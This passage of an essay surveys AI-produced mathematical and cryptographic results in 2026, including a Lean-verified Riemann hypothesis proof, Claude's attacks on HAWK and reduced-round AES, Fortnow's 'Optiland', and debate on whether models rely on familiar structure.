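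A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. This match matters because a flawless proof of a different statement would not establish the hypothesis. Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that using checkers in different programming languages helps, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

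This is an extreme case of an answer that is much easier to check than to find. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, a single line of 40 characters has about 10⁷² possible forms, so blind search would not find even the first line. The certificate is also of limited use to people. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided whether to pay. The community's certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge says his argument also proves a more general version.

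Three months earlier, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but in the attempt it proved a weaker result about the zeros, which Anthropic checked in Lean. The company said at the time that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a full proof. Unlike a "no" from an NP solver, Claude's failure didn't rule out a proof of feasible length.

Mathematicians have checked other results from 2026 to varying degrees. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the model used well-known ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had expected to matter in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote in a commentary requested by OpenAI that no earlier AI proof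 had come close to this standard. Quanta Magazine reports that people improved the result within weeks.

OpenAI announced another batch of results in August. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen (2026) was impressed that it included new lower bounds on circuit size and a result on a problem he had worked on for years. His post gives first impressions, so it isn't an independent check of the proofs.

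In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and also carries a million-dollar prize. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), many people found the result credible by November, but no institution had formally recognised it. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said OpenAI followed the same route they had. Some critics accuse the company of using unpublished research, which it denies.

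Claude agents also wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, people gave them encouragement and a one-line statement of the theorem, but no mathematics. The agents' search was much easier than it would have been for a new theorem, because mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s and had already written parts of it in Lean.

A formal check can show that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the person who maintains the problem list didn't know about.

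Published successes also reveal little about how often such searches fail. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) estimates that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. It also describes a huge gap between Erdős's problems and those with a million-dollar prize. One of those prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been proved. The post's main prediction, that nobody will settle P versus NP in its author's lifetime, still stands.

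### Optiland

In his 2013 book, Fortnow imagined a world in which P = NP, with great advances in medicine, translation and image recognition. In a February talk, Fortnow (2026) said that much of this world is coming true, with the major exception that cryptography has remained secure. He calls this combination Optiland. It is surprising because a fast NP solver would break nearly all encryption.

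Optiland resembles Heuristica, the one of Impagliazzo's five worlds in which NP problems are hard only in the worst case. The two differ if today's encryption is secure, because encryption needs one-way functions, which don't exist in Heuristica. In that case, some NP problems must be hard on average.

These facts are consistent because average difficulty depends on the distribution of problems. One-way functions need only one efficient way of generating hard problems, and cryptographers have looked for one, whereas delivery companies don't choose their customers' addresses to make routes hard to find. A delivery company can also use a route that is 1% too long, while a key with 1% of its bits wrong usually decrypts nothing. Theorists don't yet have a good mathematical definition of the problems that come up in practice, so Optiland is still a description of experience rather than a sixth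 world with theorems about it.

AI models have begun to test the cryptographic half of this description. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a Claude model found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, after about 60 hours of work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. But the attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key length restores the old level of security. Nobody had been using HAWK to protect real data. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the US government's selection process, according to The Hacker News (2026).

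The same model sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It also requires the attacker to obtain the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it is useless in practice.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against lattice-based encryption, a newer family that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Three researchers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the algorithm would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. RSA isn't affected. The result still matters to complexity theorists, who study how the resources an algorithm needs grow with the size of the problem. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says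 Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites a group of cryptographers who found that, if the current standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed.

Cryptography still holds, but AI has weakened some of the arguments for particular schemes. If models broke every known public-key scheme, we might turn out to live in Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's world without public-key encryption. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who mentions this possibility but thinks the best outcome would be more confidence in the schemes that survive.

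If Optiland is a fair description, an NP solver would give an AI more than general ability requires. The solver would find the key behind encrypted data and the shortest program for any record. People can do neither, and language models became useful without these abilities.

### Familiar structure

A less favourable explanation of the same successes is that models were trained on so much human work that few tasks are new to them. On this view, they recognise a known pattern and apply a known method, and fail when neither fits. Their accuracy drops when problems are reworded and when the names in planning tasks are disguised, which supports this explanation.

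A problem can be familiar in its wording or in its structure. A model that relied only on familiar wording could not learn a game that has no instructions, so the results on ARC-AGI-3 count against that explanation. Relying on familiar structure would not set models apart from people, who do it too. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture applied known ideas from one field to another, which is how human mathematicians often make discoveries. If every new combination of known ideas counts as familiar, no success could refute the explanation that models rely on familiarity.

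Optiland itself depends on structure. Conventional planners succeed where problems have a small width, and intermediate steps make learning easier where somebody has written them down. The explanation from familiar structure further predicts that a model's competence should fall sharply outside the range of its training. To test this, researchers need tasks that have a new structure but are not too hard for people. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to provide such tasks, but its games share conventions with other games, and developers have had months to prepare their models for this type of test.

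Achille and Soatto say a high score can also mislead, because a model with enough computing power can find checkable answers by brute force and learn nothing that helps with the next task. They call such a model a "savant". They think charts of accuracy against model size encourage this, and that researchers should instead measure success per unit of time or computation.

Some of the 2026 results took a lot of computing. Claude produced a billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000, to find and refine its attack on AES. A blind search would need far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion two-token sequences, and writing them all out would take twenty billion tokens. So Claude had already learned enough from earlier work to rule out nearly everything it might have tried.
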